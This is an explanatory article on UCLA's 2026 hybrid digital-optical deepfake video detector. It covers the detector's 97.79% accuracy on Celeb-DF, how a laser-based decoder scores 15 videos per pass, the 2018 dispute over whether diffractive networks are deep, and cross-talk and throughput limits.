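# UCLA's light-based deepfake video detector and its 98% accuracy result

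## What did the UCLA team build, and why use light?

A deepfake is a video that artificial intelligence has altered or generated so that it passes for real. Software for detecting deepfakes normally runs entirely on computer chips. In 2026 three engineers at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) built a detector that uses a laser beam for the last stage. A neural network on an ordinary chip first turns each video into a pattern on a small display. The beam picks up that pattern, spreads as it crosses empty space and lands on light sensors. The video is classified as "real" or "fake" according to which of two sensor areas is brighter. One pass of the beam classifies 15 videos at once. Kashani, Chen and Ozcan (2026), in *Scalable, Energy-Efficient Optical-Neural Architecture for Multiplexed Deepfake Video Detection*, measured an accuracy of 97.79% on Celeb-DF, a public collection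 of real and face-swap videos. The 98% in headlines is this figure rounded.

Parnian Ghapandar Kashani and Shiqi Chen contributed equally to the work, and Aydogan Ozcan, whose group has worked on computing with light since at least 2018, is the corresponding author. They posted the paper as a preprint on 19 May 2026, and the journal *eLight* had published it by early October. Optics & Photonics News' *Optical Processor Focuses on Deepfake Videos* (2026) appeared on 5 October, and Dumé (2026) gave the same 97.8% in *To detect deepfake videos, researchers turn to the physics of light*, published in Physics World on 21 October. The main accuracy figure did not change between the preprint and the journal version, but the scores on a harder set of fakes apparently did, since Optics & Photonics News gives higher ones than the preprint. The same article mistakenly describes a test on 15 celebrity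 videos. The test set held 105 real and 105 fake videos, and 15 is the number the beam handles at a time.

### Face swaps and text-to-video

A face swap puts one person's face on real footage of another, so the room, body and head movements are real and only the identity is false. Daukantas, in *Generating and Detecting Deepfakes*, traces many of the tools to two designs. An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks. The first compresses a face into a short code, and the second rebuilds a face from that code. If the second network was trained on someone else's face, it produces that person's face with the first person's expression. A generative adversarial network also has two parts. One generates images and the other distinguishes them from real ones, and training them against each other improves the forgeries.

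A swap tends to leave traces within a frame and from one frame to the next, because it joins generated pixels to filmed ones. Celeb-DF's makers reduced these traces by matching colours, blending edges and smoothing the motion. Kashani and colleagues argue that some traces were bound to remain, because swapping itself creates them.

A text-to-video model generates a whole clip, people and background included, from a typed description alone. Many recent generators use diffusion. Developers add noise to pictures until only noise remains, then train a network to reverse the process. The trained network can turn pure noise into a new picture, guided by a text description. A fully generated clip has no join between filmed and generated material, so a detector that depends on finding one will miss it. Danelski quotes Kundu, one of the developers of the rival detector UNITE, as saying that many older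 detectors do not work at all when the frame contains no face. The UCLA system also begins by running a face-detection network on each frame, so it presumably cannot assess a clip without people. The 97.79% result applies to face swaps; the team tested clips from Google's text-to-video model Veo 3 separately.

### From frames to a verdict

Some detectors look for a flaw that a person thought of in advance. Kevin Pimbblet and Adejumoke Owolabi of the University of Hull, for example, compared the reflections in a subject's two eyes. The reflections largely match in real photographs but often differ in generated portraits. Pimbblet told Daukantas that the method catches "a decent chunk" of fakes but not the best ones.

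A learned detector like the UCLA team's starts without any such rule. Its developers supply many examples labeled "real" or "fake", and training adjusts the numbers inside the network until its answers match the labels as often as possible. The drawback is that the network often provides no explanation of why a given video counts as fake.

A trained detector samples only some of a video's frames, because neighbouring frames are nearly alike and processing all of them would take much more computation. The UCLA system picks 12 at random. A network converts each frame into features, which are numbers that describe properties such as texture, edges and regular patterns in the fine grain of the picture. The detector then combines the features into one score for the whole video and compares it with a threshold to classify the video as real or fake. In the UCLA system, the score is the difference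 in brightness between the two sensor areas, and the threshold is zero. Developers can adjust a threshold to catch more fakes, but the detector will then also flag more genuine videos.

A detector has to be tested on videos it wasn't trained on, because a large network can in effect memorise its training clips, and its score on them then doesn't show how well it will do on new ones. Kashani and colleagues took their test videos from the official test portion of Celeb-DF and kept them out of training entirely. This rules out memorised clips, but not a detector that has adapted to one particular way of making fakes, because the fakes in the training and test portions of Celeb-DF were made by the same process.

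### Accuracy, sensitivity and specificity

Researchers describe a detector's errors using terms from medical testing, and a "positive" result means the detector labeled the video fake. The table below applies the UCLA team's measured rates to a hypothetical 10,000 fake and 10,000 real videos.

| | Flagged as fake | Passed as real | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake videos | 9,986 | 14 | 10,000 |
| Real videos | 428 | 9,572 | 10,000 |

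Sensitivity, the share of fake videos that the detector flags, was 99.86% (9,986 of 10,000). Specificity, the share of real videos that it passes, was 95.72% (9,572 of 10,000). Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, was 97.79% (19,558 of 20,000).

The accuracy figure doesn't show that 428 of the 442 mistakes in the table are real videos flagged as fake. Accuracy also depends on the mix of real and fake videos. With equal numbers of each, it is the average of sensitivity and specificity. If only one video in a hundred were fake, the UCLA detector would be about 95.8% accurate with the same sensitivity and specificity, while a detector that labeled every video real would be 99% accurate and catch no fakes.

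### The cost of checking everything

People are poor at this task, whatever the volume. Daukantas describes a mid-2000s study in which observers correctly identified 83% of real photographs and 82% of computer-generated images. Kashani and colleagues cite a recent finding that people now catch only about 52–55% of AI-generated images, which is close to guessing. The digital forensics expert Hany Farid estimates that half of the content widely viewed on the internet is fake, according to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* (2026). His estimate covers more than video, but it gives an idea of how much a platform would have to check.

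The remaining option is software, but leading detectors often need hundreds of GFLOPs to check one video, where a GFLOP is a billion elementary operations such as additions and multiplications. At 200 GFLOPs each, a million videos would take 200 quadrillion operations, and a platform would use most of them on real videos. Kashani and colleagues add that digital detectors process videos one after another. This slightly understates what graphics chips can do, since they can process several videos in a batch, though each video still requires the same amount of arithmetic.

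### How light can calculate

Optical computing lets the physical behaviour of light stand in for some of that arithmetic. When a beam leaves a surface, light from each point spreads out and overlaps with light from all the others. Where the waves arrive in step they reinforce each other, and where they arrive out of step they cancel. The wave at any spot on the far side is therefore a weighted sum of the waves at all the starting points:

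$$u_{\text{out}}(j) = \sum_i h(j,i)\, u_{\text{in}}(i)$$

Here $u_{\text{in}}(i)$ is the wave at point $i$ of the starting surface and $u_{\text{out}}(j)$ is the wave at point $j$ on the far side. Each has a strength and a phase, which is how far the wave is through its cycle. The weight $h(j,i)$ depends only on the wavelength and the positions of the two points. Calculating all the sums means multiplying a long list of numbers by a very large table of weights, and most of the computation in a neural network consists of multiplications like this. Light completes the multiplication in the time it takes to cross the gap, about a nanosecond for every 30 centimetres, without any transistors switching.

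The display in the UCLA set-up provides about two million usable points. With two million points on the far side as well, a chip that worked through the formula term by term would need about four trillion multiplications for a single pass. In practice, programmers would use the fast Fourier transform, a standard shortcut that cuts the work by a factor of thousands. The UCLA team uses it to simulate its own apparatus. Light's advantage over a chip is therefore much smaller than the four trillion figure implies, and the laser, display and sensors also draw power.

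Empty space also performs only this one multiplication, and its weights are fixed. Engineers can choose the pattern that goes into the beam or put surfaces with a designed relief in its path. But a chain of weighted sums is only another weighted sum, and neural networks owe much of their power to nonlinear steps, in which doubling the input does not double the output. After the beam leaves the UCLA display, the only nonlinear step comes at the sensors, which register the square of the wave's strength. Partly for this reason, the chip in front of the beam still does a lot of computation, about 2.7 GFLOPs per frame, or some 32 GFLOPs for a 12-frame video. The light replaces the final stage, in which a purely digital detector would turn the features into a verdict.

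### From printed plates to deepfakes

Ozcan's group first demonstrated the idea in 2018 with a device that recognised objects using only light. According to *UCLA engineers develop artificial intelligence device that identifies objects* (2018), an announcement from UCLA's engineering school, the researchers began with a computer simulation and then 3D-printed a series of thin polymer plates, each 8 centimetres square. The uneven surface of each plate held tens of thousands of tiny pixels, which redirected the light and acted as neurons. The researchers used deep learning to shape the surfaces so that most of the light from each type of object reached a spot assigned to that type. Ozcan compared the device to a maze of glass and mirrors in which the exit that most of the light takes identifies the object.

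The device sorted handwritten digits and items of clothing, two standard tests in AI research. It used terahertz radiation, with waves just under a millimetre long. The team could reproduce it for less than $50. UCLA Samueli stressed that the device ran without consuming energy. That is true of the plates, but the terahertz source that lit the objects needed power.

The deepfake detector draws on several later steps. In 2019 the group introduced paired sensors. Brightness can't be negative, but the difference between two sensors' readings can, so the system can produce both positive and negative scores. In 2020 the group published a way of training such devices to tolerate slightly misaligned parts. CNSI, UCLA's nanosystems institute, describes another project that senses vibrations in structures. A specially shaped optical surface moves with the structure and imprints the motion on a passing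 wave, and a small digital neural network then decodes the result.

The closest forerunner has its digital and optical stages in the opposite order. In 2025 Chen, Ozcan and three colleagues published an image generator in *Nature* that pairs a digital encoder with an optical decoder. As UCLA Samueli's *Sustainable Generative AI* explains, the researchers train the two together, and the light then produces a picture in a single pass. Optics & Photonics News' *Photonics Takes the Energy Out of AI* reported results comparable to those of digital generators, using much less energy. The deepfake detector also divides the work between digital and optical parts, but it judges images instead of making them.

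The 2018 device needed no camera or digital image because light from the object went straight into the plates. The deepfake detector loses that advantage because a video on a platform is already a digital file. The system has to process the file on a chip and convert it back into light through a display before the optical stage can use it. The case for using light therefore has to rest on how efficiently the optical stage handles many videos together.

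### A cheap first filter

Kashani and colleagues propose using the system for initial screening, not for final decisions about whether a video is real. It would check every video using few resources and forward suspicious ones to a slower, more sophisticated digital model. They expect the number of videos per pass to grow with the area of the optics, and they argue that an attacker would find a physical device harder to copy and study than software.

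The lopsided errors suit this role, because a fake that the first stage misses won't be caught later, while a real video that it wrongly flags is checked again. The team therefore accepts a specificity of about 96% and expects the extra work for the second stage to be minimal, though that depends on the share of videos that are fake. Where genuine videos far outnumber fakes, the roughly 4% of genuine videos flagged by mistake could make up most of what the second stage receives. The more computationally demanding second-stage model would still not have to process the other 96% of genuine videos, provided that the filter performs as well on a platform's videos as it did on Celeb-DF.

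## How does the system turn a video into a verdict?

Kashani and colleagues call the neural network on the chip the digital encoder. It turns video frames into a phase pattern, a map of how long to delay each point of the laser beam. The optical decoder is everything the light passes through between that pattern and the sensors. In the version they built and tested, they trained only the encoder.

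### Reading the frames

Once the face-detection network has found the face in each of the 12 randomly chosen frames, the system crops the frames to the face and standardises them. In a face swap the background is real footage, so cropping loses little evidence and leaves the later networks much less to process. A second run on the same clip uses different random frames, so it may give a different verdict.

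Two convolutional neural networks then process each cropped frame. A convolutional network slides small grids of weights across a picture. At each position, it multiplies the values under the grid by the weights and adds the results. One grid might give a large total where a light area meets a dark one, and another might do so where the skin has a certain texture. Further layers repeat the process on these totals, with a nonlinear step in between, so they respond to larger structures such as the outline of a jaw. Training sets all the weights, and the developers don't specify what any grid should detect.

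The first network works on the frame's pixels, and the second works on its frequency content. A Fourier transform calculates that content by rewriting the picture as a sum of coarse and fine striped patterns running in every direction. The transform helps with flaws that repeat. For example, software that enlarges a small generated face to fit the footage can leave a faint regular grid all over the skin. The grid may change each pixel by too little to notice, but in the transform its whole effect collects at a few points. *Snapshot 3D image projection using a diffractive decoder* (Işıl, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar encoder that the same laboratory built for a 3D display. The encoder's Fourier branch learns filters that act on the whole image at once, while its convolutional branch extracts local detail at several scales.

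An attention gate merges the two sets of features. This kind of gate calculates a weight for each feature and multiplies the feature by it, so the frequency features can count for more in one frame and the pixel features in another. A final layer, in which every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs, turns the merged features into a phase pattern with values from 0 up to 2π. The pattern only has to steer light to the correct sensor, so it doesn't need to resemble a face.

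Each frame gets its own pattern, and the software arranges the 12 patterns of a video together on the display. In the preprint, both digital networks process every frame separately, although Optics & Photonics News lists temporal information among the things they extract. Frames picked at random are also rarely neighbours, so the system is unlikely to detect flicker between one frame and the next, which is one of the traces a face swap can leave.

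### The laser, the display and the camera

The phase pattern goes to a spatial light modulator (SLM), a small liquid-crystal display that here delays light instead of dimming it. The team used a commercial model with 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, each 8 micrometres wide, that showed 60 patterns a second. The patterns for 15 videos fill almost the whole display, so each frame gets about 11,000 pixels on average.

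A green laser with a wavelength of 520 nanometres supplies the light. A cylindrical lens adjusts the beam's shape, and a polariser aligns the light's direction of vibration with the liquid crystal. A microscope objective then focuses the beam through a pinhole a tenth of a millimetre wide to remove irregularities. Another lens widens the beam so that it lights the display evenly.

After the display, two lenses with focal lengths of 100 millimetres reproduce the wave in front of the camera, and from there it spreads towards the sensor. Another lens shrinks the result, because the display is about 15 millimetres wide and the camera's sensor only about 11. The camera serves as 30 separate light sensors. Software averages the brightness over two assigned areas for each video and ignores the rest of the image. It also corrects for uneven lighting, using a picture the team took with the display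 set to a uniform delay.

The camera's exposure lasts a hundredth of a second, and the display needs about a sixtieth of a second to show a new pattern. The light crosses the bench in a few nanoseconds, so its speed barely affects how fast this set-up works.

### From delays to brightness

A complex number can record both the strength and the phase of a wave at one point. The display leaves the strength alone and changes the phase, so just after the display the wave is

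$$u_0(x,y) = e^{i\Phi(x,y)}$$

Here $x$ and $y$ give the position on the display, $\Phi(x,y)$ is the delay the encoder wrote there, and $i$ is the square root of −1. A value of π delays the wave by half a cycle, or 260 nanometres for this laser. A value of 2π delays it by a full cycle, which has the same effect as no delay, so the encoder needs no larger values.

The strength of $u_0$ is 1 everywhere. A camera right against the display would therefore record an evenly lit rectangle, whatever the encoder had written. The pattern affects brightness only after the light has travelled some distance and waves from different points overlap. Işıl and colleagues write the weighted sum for this step in its standard form, with Fourier transforms:

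$$u_d = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\{\mathcal{F}\{u_0\}\cdot H\}, \qquad H(f_x,f_y) = e^{\,2\pi i d\sqrt{1/\lambda^2 - f_x^2 - f_y^2}}$$

Here $u_d$ is the wave after a distance $d$, $\lambda$ is the wavelength, $\mathcal{F}$ is the Fourier transform, and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ is its inverse. The transform splits the wave into striped patterns, and $f_x$ and $f_y$ are the numbers of stripes per unit of length in each direction. Each pattern corresponds to a flat wave leaving the display at its own angle, and finer stripes give steeper angles. Multiplying by $H$ adds the phase that each flat wave gains over the distance $d$, and the inverse transform recombines the waves.

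$H$ doesn't change the strength of these waves, except that it is zero for stripes finer than the wavelength, whose waves don't travel. This exception hardly matters here because the finest stripes the display can show repeat every two pixels, or 16 micrometres, about 30 times the wavelength. They turn the light by just under 2 degrees.

The camera then registers the intensity, which is the square of the wave's strength:

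$$I(x,y) = |u_d(x,y)|^2$$

A hypothetical example with two display points and two sensors shows how a delay can decide a verdict. Suppose light from both points travels equally far to sensor A, but light from the second point travels half a wavelength further than light from the first to reach sensor B. If the encoder delays neither point, the waves arrive in step at A, where the intensity is (1 + 1)² = 4, and cancel at B, where it is (1 − 1)² = 0. If the encoder delays the second point by half a cycle, the waves cancel at A and reinforce each other at B. In general, delaying the second point by $\varphi$ gives an intensity of 2 + 2 cos $\varphi$ at A and 2 − 2 cos $\varphi$ at B. The encoder can therefore send the light to either sensor by changing this delay, without changing the space in between.

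### Why there are two sensor areas

The sign of the score gives the verdict. Brightness can't be negative, but the laboratory's paired sensors make a negative score possible. In *Class-specific Differential Detection in Diffractive Optical Neural Networks Improves Inference Accuracy* (2019), Li, Mengu and colleagues gave each category its own pair of sensors.

They tested the idea in simulations of a five-layer optical network that sorted images into ten categories. Accuracy on handwritten digits rose from 97.51% to 98.54%. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of small photographs that they converted to greyscale, it rose from 45.20% to 48.51%. They also trained the weight given to each sensor in a pair, and the two weights came out nearly equal, so plain subtraction was already close to the best choice. These gains don't carry over directly to deepfake detection, which has only two categories. One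 sensor for "fake" and one for "real" already make a pair, and the UCLA system needs only one pair for each video.

For example, if a video's brightness readings are 142 in the "fake" area and 118 in the "real" area (invented numbers, in arbitrary units), the difference is +24 and the verdict is "fake". Dividing the difference by the sum of the readings, 260, gives a normalised score of about +0.09. A video with readings of 97 in the "fake" area and 131 in the "real" area would have a difference of −34, a score of about −0.15 and a verdict of "real".

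The subtraction also protects the verdict from changes in the laser's brightness. If the beam dims by a tenth, the first video's readings fall to 127.8 and 106.2, but the normalised score stays at +0.09. With a single sensor and a fixed threshold of 130, the same dimming would have changed the verdict from "fake" to "real".

### Training through simulated light

Developers train a neural network by measuring how wrong its answers are and calculating how a small change in each weight would affect the error. They then adjust all the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeat this many times. The calculation needs a formula for every step between the weights and the answer, including the light's passage through the optics. The team therefore trained the encoder with a digital twin, a computer simulation of the whole optical system. The equations above are all smooth, so the calculation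 can run backwards from the score, through the squaring and the propagation, to the phase pattern and the encoder's weights.

During training, the team also rescaled the scores by a factor called a temperature, solely to speed up learning. Small differences in brightness can give a weak training signal, and rescaling can strengthen it. The factor does not affect the final verdicts, because multiplying a score by a positive number never changes its sign.

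The optical path in the tested set-up had no trainable parts, although Kashani and colleagues describe the encoder and the optical decoder as jointly trained. The engineers chose the distance and the sensor positions so that light from one video would largely miss the sensors for neighbouring videos, and the encoder learned to produce patterns that worked with those choices. After training, the engineers replaced the simulation with real light. Accuracy was 98.12% in the simulation and 97.79% on the bench, so the simulation modelled the real optics well.

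### What diffractive layers add

The decoder can also contain diffractive layers, which are thin surfaces with a trained relief, like the plates from 2018. The number of layers is $K$, and the tested set-up has $K = 0$. A layer delays the light by a different amount at each point, as the display does, but its delays stay the same for every video. If layer $k$ causes a delay of $\phi_k(x,y)$, the wave that leaves it is the arriving wave multiplied by $e^{i\phi_k(x,y)}$. Training in the digital twin adjusts $\phi_k$ along with the encoder's weights. A manufacturer could then etch the finished relief into a transparent material, and the layer itself would need no power.

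A trained layer can treat each part of the beam differently, while empty space spreads the light from every point of the display in the same way. Işıl and colleagues argue that extra computing to prepare the display's pattern can't fully replace trained layers. Without them, the light spreads in one fixed way after it leaves the display, whatever the pattern. The display also controls only the light's phase, while several layers together can shape both its phase and its strength.

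Their simulations of the 3D display support the argument. The display had to project four different images at four depths at once. With empty space as the decoder, the correlation between the projected and intended images was 0.79, where 1 is a perfect match. One trained layer raised it to 0.92 and three layers to 0.93. Part of the first improvement may come from having more adjustable points, since the display had 32 by 32 pixels and the layer 256 by 256. In a separate simulation, Işıl and colleagues enlarged the display to 192 by 192 pixels, which raised the correlation with empty space to 0.88. Adding a layer to the larger display brought it to 0.92. *Optical generative models*, the laboratory's 2025 paper on generating images with light, also reports that trained layers could separate several images that one pattern carried at different wavelengths, while empty space couldn't because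 the channels interfered too strongly.

Projecting whole images is much harder for the optics than making one of two spots brighter, so these results don't show that a deepfake detector needs layers. Kashani and colleagues did find that one or two layers raised accuracy on a harder set of face swaps, but the preprint's results with layers come from simulations.

### The 2018 dispute over depth

Since the laboratory's first device, researchers have disagreed about whether such layers form a deep neural network. *All-Optical Machine Learning Using Diffractive Deep Neural Networks* (2018) presented the printed plates as a deep learning framework that could perform any function the network could statistically learn. In September 2018, Wei, Huang and colleagues called this a mischaracterisation in *Comment on "All-optical machine learning using diffractive deep neural networks"*.

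Their main objection was that the plates are linear. Write $P$ for a stretch of empty space and $T_k$ for the delays in layer $k$. The wave at the sensors is then

$$u_{\text{out}} = P\,T_K\,P \cdots T_2\,P\,T_1\,P\,u_0 = M u_0$$

Every $P$ and $T_k$ is a matrix, a table of weights for a weighted sum, so even a thousand plates are equivalent to a single matrix, $M$. Nonlinear steps prevent this reduction in a deep network on a chip. Wei and colleagues concluded that the plates could do no more than a single-layer perceptron, the simplest kind of neural network, and preferred to call the device a hologram. They also objected that the plates are fixed once printed, so they can't keep learning.

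They derived a limit from the linearity as well. Let $a$ and $b$ be the waves from two different inputs, each with a total power of 1, and let $I_a$ and $I_b$ be the intensities that they produce at the sensors. Then

$$\sum_j |I_a(j) - I_b(j)| \le 2\,\|a - b\|$$

The sum runs over all points $j$ on the sensor, and $\|a-b\|$ is the distance between the two waves, the square root of the summed squared differences. If the total light is 1 and the distance is 0.01, the sensor images can differ by at most 0.02. Noise could easily hide a difference that small. It will therefore be hard for linear optics to separate two inputs that are nearly the same point by point, even if a person or a nonlinear network could tell them apart immediately.

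In *Response to Comment on "All-optical machine learning using diffractive deep neural networks"*, Mengu, Luo and colleagues (2018) accepted that a single matrix describes the whole stack, but replied that one physical layer can't in general produce every matrix that several layers can. In their simulations with one, three and five layers, the deeper stacks classified digits and clothing more accurately and put a larger share of the light on the correct sensor. They took this as proof that the network has depth. They added that the original paper had already discussed nonlinear materials and plates made from reprogrammable displays. Mengu, Luo and Rivenson (2018) made the same case in *Analysis of Diffractive Optical Neural Networks* and also looked at combining the layers with electronic networks.

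Mengu and colleagues' reply was weaker on the limit for similar inputs. They answered that ordinary deep networks also fail when someone makes tiny, deliberate changes to an image. But those networks fail by giving different answers to two images they should treat alike. Wei and colleagues were concerned about the opposite failure, in which the optics can't separate two images that differ in an important way.

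Both sides agreed on the physics, and much of the dispute was about the word "deep". Wei and colleagues were right that the plates weren't a deep network in the usual sense, which involves nonlinear steps between layers, but extra plates can still be useful, as Mengu and colleagues argued.

Neither argument applies directly to the deepfake detector. With $K = 0$, the matrix $M$ is just $P$, a single stretch of propagation with no trained values, so there is no stack to collapse and no advantage from several trained layers. The limit on separating similar inputs still holds for the light, but it matters much less because the light carries the encoder's pattern, not the video itself. The encoder is nonlinear and can give two nearly identical videos very different patterns. In the two-point example, changing one delay from zero to half a cycle moves all the light from one sensor to the other.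 The objection about fixed plates doesn't apply either, since the team can retrain the encoder without changing the optics.

### What the light contributes

The propagation is linear in the wave $u_0$, but it isn't linear in the delays that the encoder writes, because turning a delay into a wave and squaring the wave at the sensor are both nonlinear steps. Multiplying out the square shows what the optics calculate. Before normalisation, the score $S$ for a video is

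$$S = \sum_{m,n} G_{mn}\cos(\Phi_m - \Phi_n + \theta_{mn})$$

Here $m$ and $n$ each run over the points of the display, and $\Phi_m$ is the delay at point $m$. $G_{mn}$ and $\theta_{mn}$ depend on the wavelength, the lenses, the distances and the positions of the two sensor areas, but are the same for every video. The light in effect compares the delays at every pair of points and adds up the results with fixed weights. In the two-point example, the formula reduces to $4\cos\varphi$.

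Some of these pairs join points that belong to different frames of the same video. According to the preprint, the optics do a real part of the computation by combining the 12 frames into one score. But the geometry determines the weights, and the encoder has to adapt to them. The encoder also matters to the system's performance. When the team removed some of its convolutional layers and kept the same optical design, accuracy fell by about 5.5% and specificity by almost 11%.

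The light carries a pattern that the encoder has already computed, not the video's own pixels, and in these tests it then crossed a path with no trained parts. If the system has detected some general property of generated video, the encoder detected it. This makes it hard to accept Kashani and colleagues' conclusion that the optical decoder is "extracting fundamental physical features". They base that conclusion on the system also doing well on clips from a text-to-video model after a short round of further training.

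Untrained optics can still be useful. AlphaGalileo's *Optical Computing* describes a device in which a printed layer first scrambles the incoming light at random, and a small digital network with as few as 1,000 weights then learns to interpret the result. The device reached 97–99% accuracy on tasks such as recognising hand-drawn figures. Its optics leave much less computation for the chip, whereas the deepfake detector's chip does most of the computation before the light is involved.

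A digital replacement for the light could be very simple. The encoder's final layer could produce one number for each frame instead of a pattern with thousands of values, and the chip could average the 12 numbers. Even a weighted sum over all of the roughly 135,000 display points for one video would take only about 270,000 operations, less than a thousandth of one percent of the encoder's work. It's unclear whether such a detector would be as accurate, because the preprint compares the optics with two other digital decoders. One, a classifier built from decision trees, reached only 62.62% on Celeb-DF, perhaps partly because decision trees don't normally allow the backward calculation that trains the encoder through the optics. The other, a deep network with several layers, reached 98.24%, slightly more than the optical version.

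The accuracy results therefore show that a fixed optical path can take over the last step with almost no loss of accuracy. They don't show that light detects deepfakes better than a chip. The optical path processes all the videos on the display in the same pass.

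## How can it check 15 videos at once?

Each video in a batch gets its own patch of the display and its own pair of sensor areas, which together form a video channel. All $L$ channels share one laser beam, one set of lenses and one camera picture, so a single pass of the light checks all $L$ videos. Engineers call this spatial multiplexing.

### Dividing up the display

The encoder's patterns cover 1,920 by 1,056 pixels, and zeros fill the narrow strip that remains. A grid of five columns and three rows would divide this area evenly among 15 videos and fit Kashani and colleagues' description of where individual channels lie. Each channel would then measure about 3.1 by 2.8 millimetres.

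Each of a video's 12 frames gets 11,264 pixels, but each frame's pattern may contain far fewer independent values. The team's designs include an interpolation factor, which presumably sets how much the software enlarges each pattern to fit its patch. According to *Degree-of-polarization modulation for high-dimensional optical computing*, designers of optical processors with such displays always group pixels into uniform blocks, because controlling pixels individually weakens the signal relative to the noise and lowers accuracy.

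### Cross-talk

Nothing physically separates the channels, so light from one video can reach the sensors of another, which is called cross-talk. The display can turn light by almost 2 degrees, enough to move it about 3 millimetres sideways, roughly the width of a channel, over 10 centimetres.

The distance the light travels has to be a compromise between mixing each video's frames and keeping the videos apart. Light from a video's frames must overlap at the sensors for the optics to combine them into one score. In a five-by-three grid, light from the side of a channel has to drift about 1.5 millimetres sideways to reach the middle, which takes at least 4.7 centimetres of travel. But light from the near side of the next channel can reach the same spot over the same distance. Distance alone therefore can't keep the videos apart, so the sensor positions and the encoder's training matter too.

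Even a little stray light can matter, because the waves add up before the sensor squares them. If $a$ is the strength of a channel's own wave at some point, $b$ the strength of the stray wave and $\delta$ the phase difference between them, the intensity is

$$I = a^2 + b^2 + 2ab\cos\delta$$

Suppose the stray light has 1% of the power, so that $b = 0.1a$. The intensity at that point can then be anywhere from 0.81 to 1.21 times its undisturbed value. Averaging over a sensor area weakens the effect, since $\delta$ varies from point to point and the changes partly cancel. The remaining effect depends on which videos share the display, so a video that scores close to zero could be classified differently if shown with other videos. The team reshuffled the videos for each round of testing, and the reported accuracy is an average over many combinations.

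### Channels near the edge

In the 15-video experiment, accuracy was about 97–99% in every channel, but channels 4 and 15 did worse than in the simulation. Both lie near the edges or corners of the camera's image. Kashani and colleagues think the likely causes are off-axis aberrations and other imperfections in the set-up. A simple lens works best for light close to its central axis. Light from the edge of the display passes through the lenses further out or at an angle, so it can arrive blurred or slightly displaced, and some of it may miss its sensor area.

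Position can't be the whole explanation, though, because 12 of the 15 channels in a five-by-three grid touch an edge, and most of them matched the simulation well. When the team later tested clips from Veo 3, the largest discrepancy was in channel 12, near the bottom edge. A fixed lens flaw should have affected the same channels both times, unless someone realigned the parts in between. An operator could correct a steady error by running known videos through each channel and moving that channel's threshold away from zero. This wouldn't remove cross-talk, which changes with every batch.

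### Fifteen videos or eighteen

The team also built a version that processes 18 videos per pass, using 16 frames from each. Both versions classified videos from Celeb-DF. Optics & Photonics News reports the same bench accuracies, rounded, for the journal version of the paper.

| | 15 videos | 18 videos |
|---|---|---|
| Frames per video | 12 | 16 |
| Frames per pass | 180 | 288 |
| Display pixels per video | 135,168 | 112,640 |
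| Display pixels per frame | 11,264 | 7,040 |
| Accuracy in simulation | 98.12% | 96.46% |
| Accuracy on the bench | 97.79% | 96.13% |
| Standard deviation across channels, on the bench | 0.62 points | 1.33 points |

Kashani and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to cross-talk from the tighter packing. Accuracy drops by 1.66 percentage points both in the simulation and on the bench, so flaws in the real lenses can't explain the loss, although they may have contributed to the wider spread between channels. But each frame in the 18-video version also has 37.5% fewer pixels, and its encoder was trained for a different layout. A version with 18 videos and 12 frames would help show how much the packing itself matters.

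Nearly all the extra errors with 18 videos were real videos flagged as fake. Sensitivity stayed at about 100%, so an accuracy of 96.13% on equal numbers of real and fake videos implies a specificity of about 92.3%. The share of real videos wrongly flagged rose from 4.3% to about 7.7%. Specificity probably suffers first because more real videos than fake ones score close to zero. With 15 videos, real ones already crossed the threshold about 30 times as often as fake ones. If a real video scores −0.03 and a fake one +0.20 (invented numbers), a disturbance of 0.05 can change the verdict on the real video but not on the fake one.

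Surprisingly, the 18-video version separated the two groups of scores slightly better. Kashani and colleagues measured the separation with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, $D$. For any threshold $t$, take the share of real videos that score below it and subtract the share of fake videos that do. $D$ is the largest difference that any threshold gives. The share of real videos below the threshold is the specificity, and the share of fake videos below it is 1 minus the sensitivity, so

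$$D = \max_t\,\big[\text{specificity}(t) + \text{sensitivity}(t) - 1\big]$$

With equal numbers of real and fake videos, the best accuracy any threshold could give is $(1 + D)/2$. In bench tests, $D$ averaged 0.9733 with 15 videos and 0.9810 with 18, so the best possible accuracies are about 98.67% and 99.05%.

So most of its lost accuracy came from a threshold of zero that no longer suited the scores. Cross-talk that varied randomly between batches would tend to reduce $D$ by making the two groups overlap more, so it may not be the main cause, unless the four extra frames per video made up for it. New thresholds could recover much of the lost accuracy, but the team would have to choose them using separate videos, because thresholds fitted to the test videos would make the results look too good. After a short round of further training for both, the 18-video version was also slightly more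 accurate than the 15-video one on clips from Veo 3, so tighter packing doesn't seem to lower accuracy by a fixed amount.

### What "at once" means

The system classifies a batch of 180 still frames, 12 from each of 15 clips. Kashani and colleagues call the inputs video streams, but they aren't live feeds. The system can't classify the first video until the chip has encoded the other 14.

Each verdict also depends only on the sampled frames. If one second of a ten-second clip is forged, the chance that 12 random frames all miss it is about 0.9¹², or 28%. With 16 frames, it is about 19%. Even if one or two frames catch the forged second, the genuine frames may outweigh them in the score. To monitor a live feed, an operator would have to keep collecting new frames and running new passes.

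### The chip sets the pace

The display's 60 patterns a second would allow 60 × 15 = 900 videos a second. At 2.7 GFLOPs per frame, the encoder would have to perform about 29 trillion operations a second. The most powerful graphics chips can do that in principle, but neural networks rarely run at a chip's theoretical peak, and the system also has to unpack the video files and find the faces.

The slower of the two stages limits the number of videos per second, $T$:

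$$T = \min\left(LR,\ \frac{C}{Nc}\right)$$

Here $R$ is the number of passes per second, $C$ is the number of operations per second the chip delivers in practice, $N$ is the number of frames per video and $c$ is the number of operations per frame. $L$ affects only the display's limit. A chip that delivers 10 trillion operations a second could encode about 309 videos a second at 12 frames each, and the display would need to change only 21 times a second to keep up. At 16 frames each, it could encode only about 231, so the 18-video version checks fewer videos per second than the 15-video one when the chip is the bottleneck.

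A faster display wouldn't help then either. For their energy estimate, Kashani and colleagues assume 120 to 180 patterns a second, two to three times the rate they used in the lab. That would raise the display's limit to between 1,800 and 2,700 videos a second, and the encoder would need 58 to 87 trillion operations a second to match it.

### Is digital detection really sequential?

A fully digital detector could also process videos in a batch, as the UCLA system's own encoder does, but each extra video would require more arithmetic on a chip. In the optical stage, filling an empty channel takes almost no extra resources because the laser, display and camera are already running.

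This advantage applies only to the last stage. The team's all-digital alternative, which uses a deep digital decoder, matched the optics in accuracy. Their energy estimates imply that this decoder needs about a fifth as much arithmetic as the encoder, so replacing it with optics would let the same chip handle about 21% more videos per second. The gain would be even smaller if the optics replaced a simpler digital decoder.

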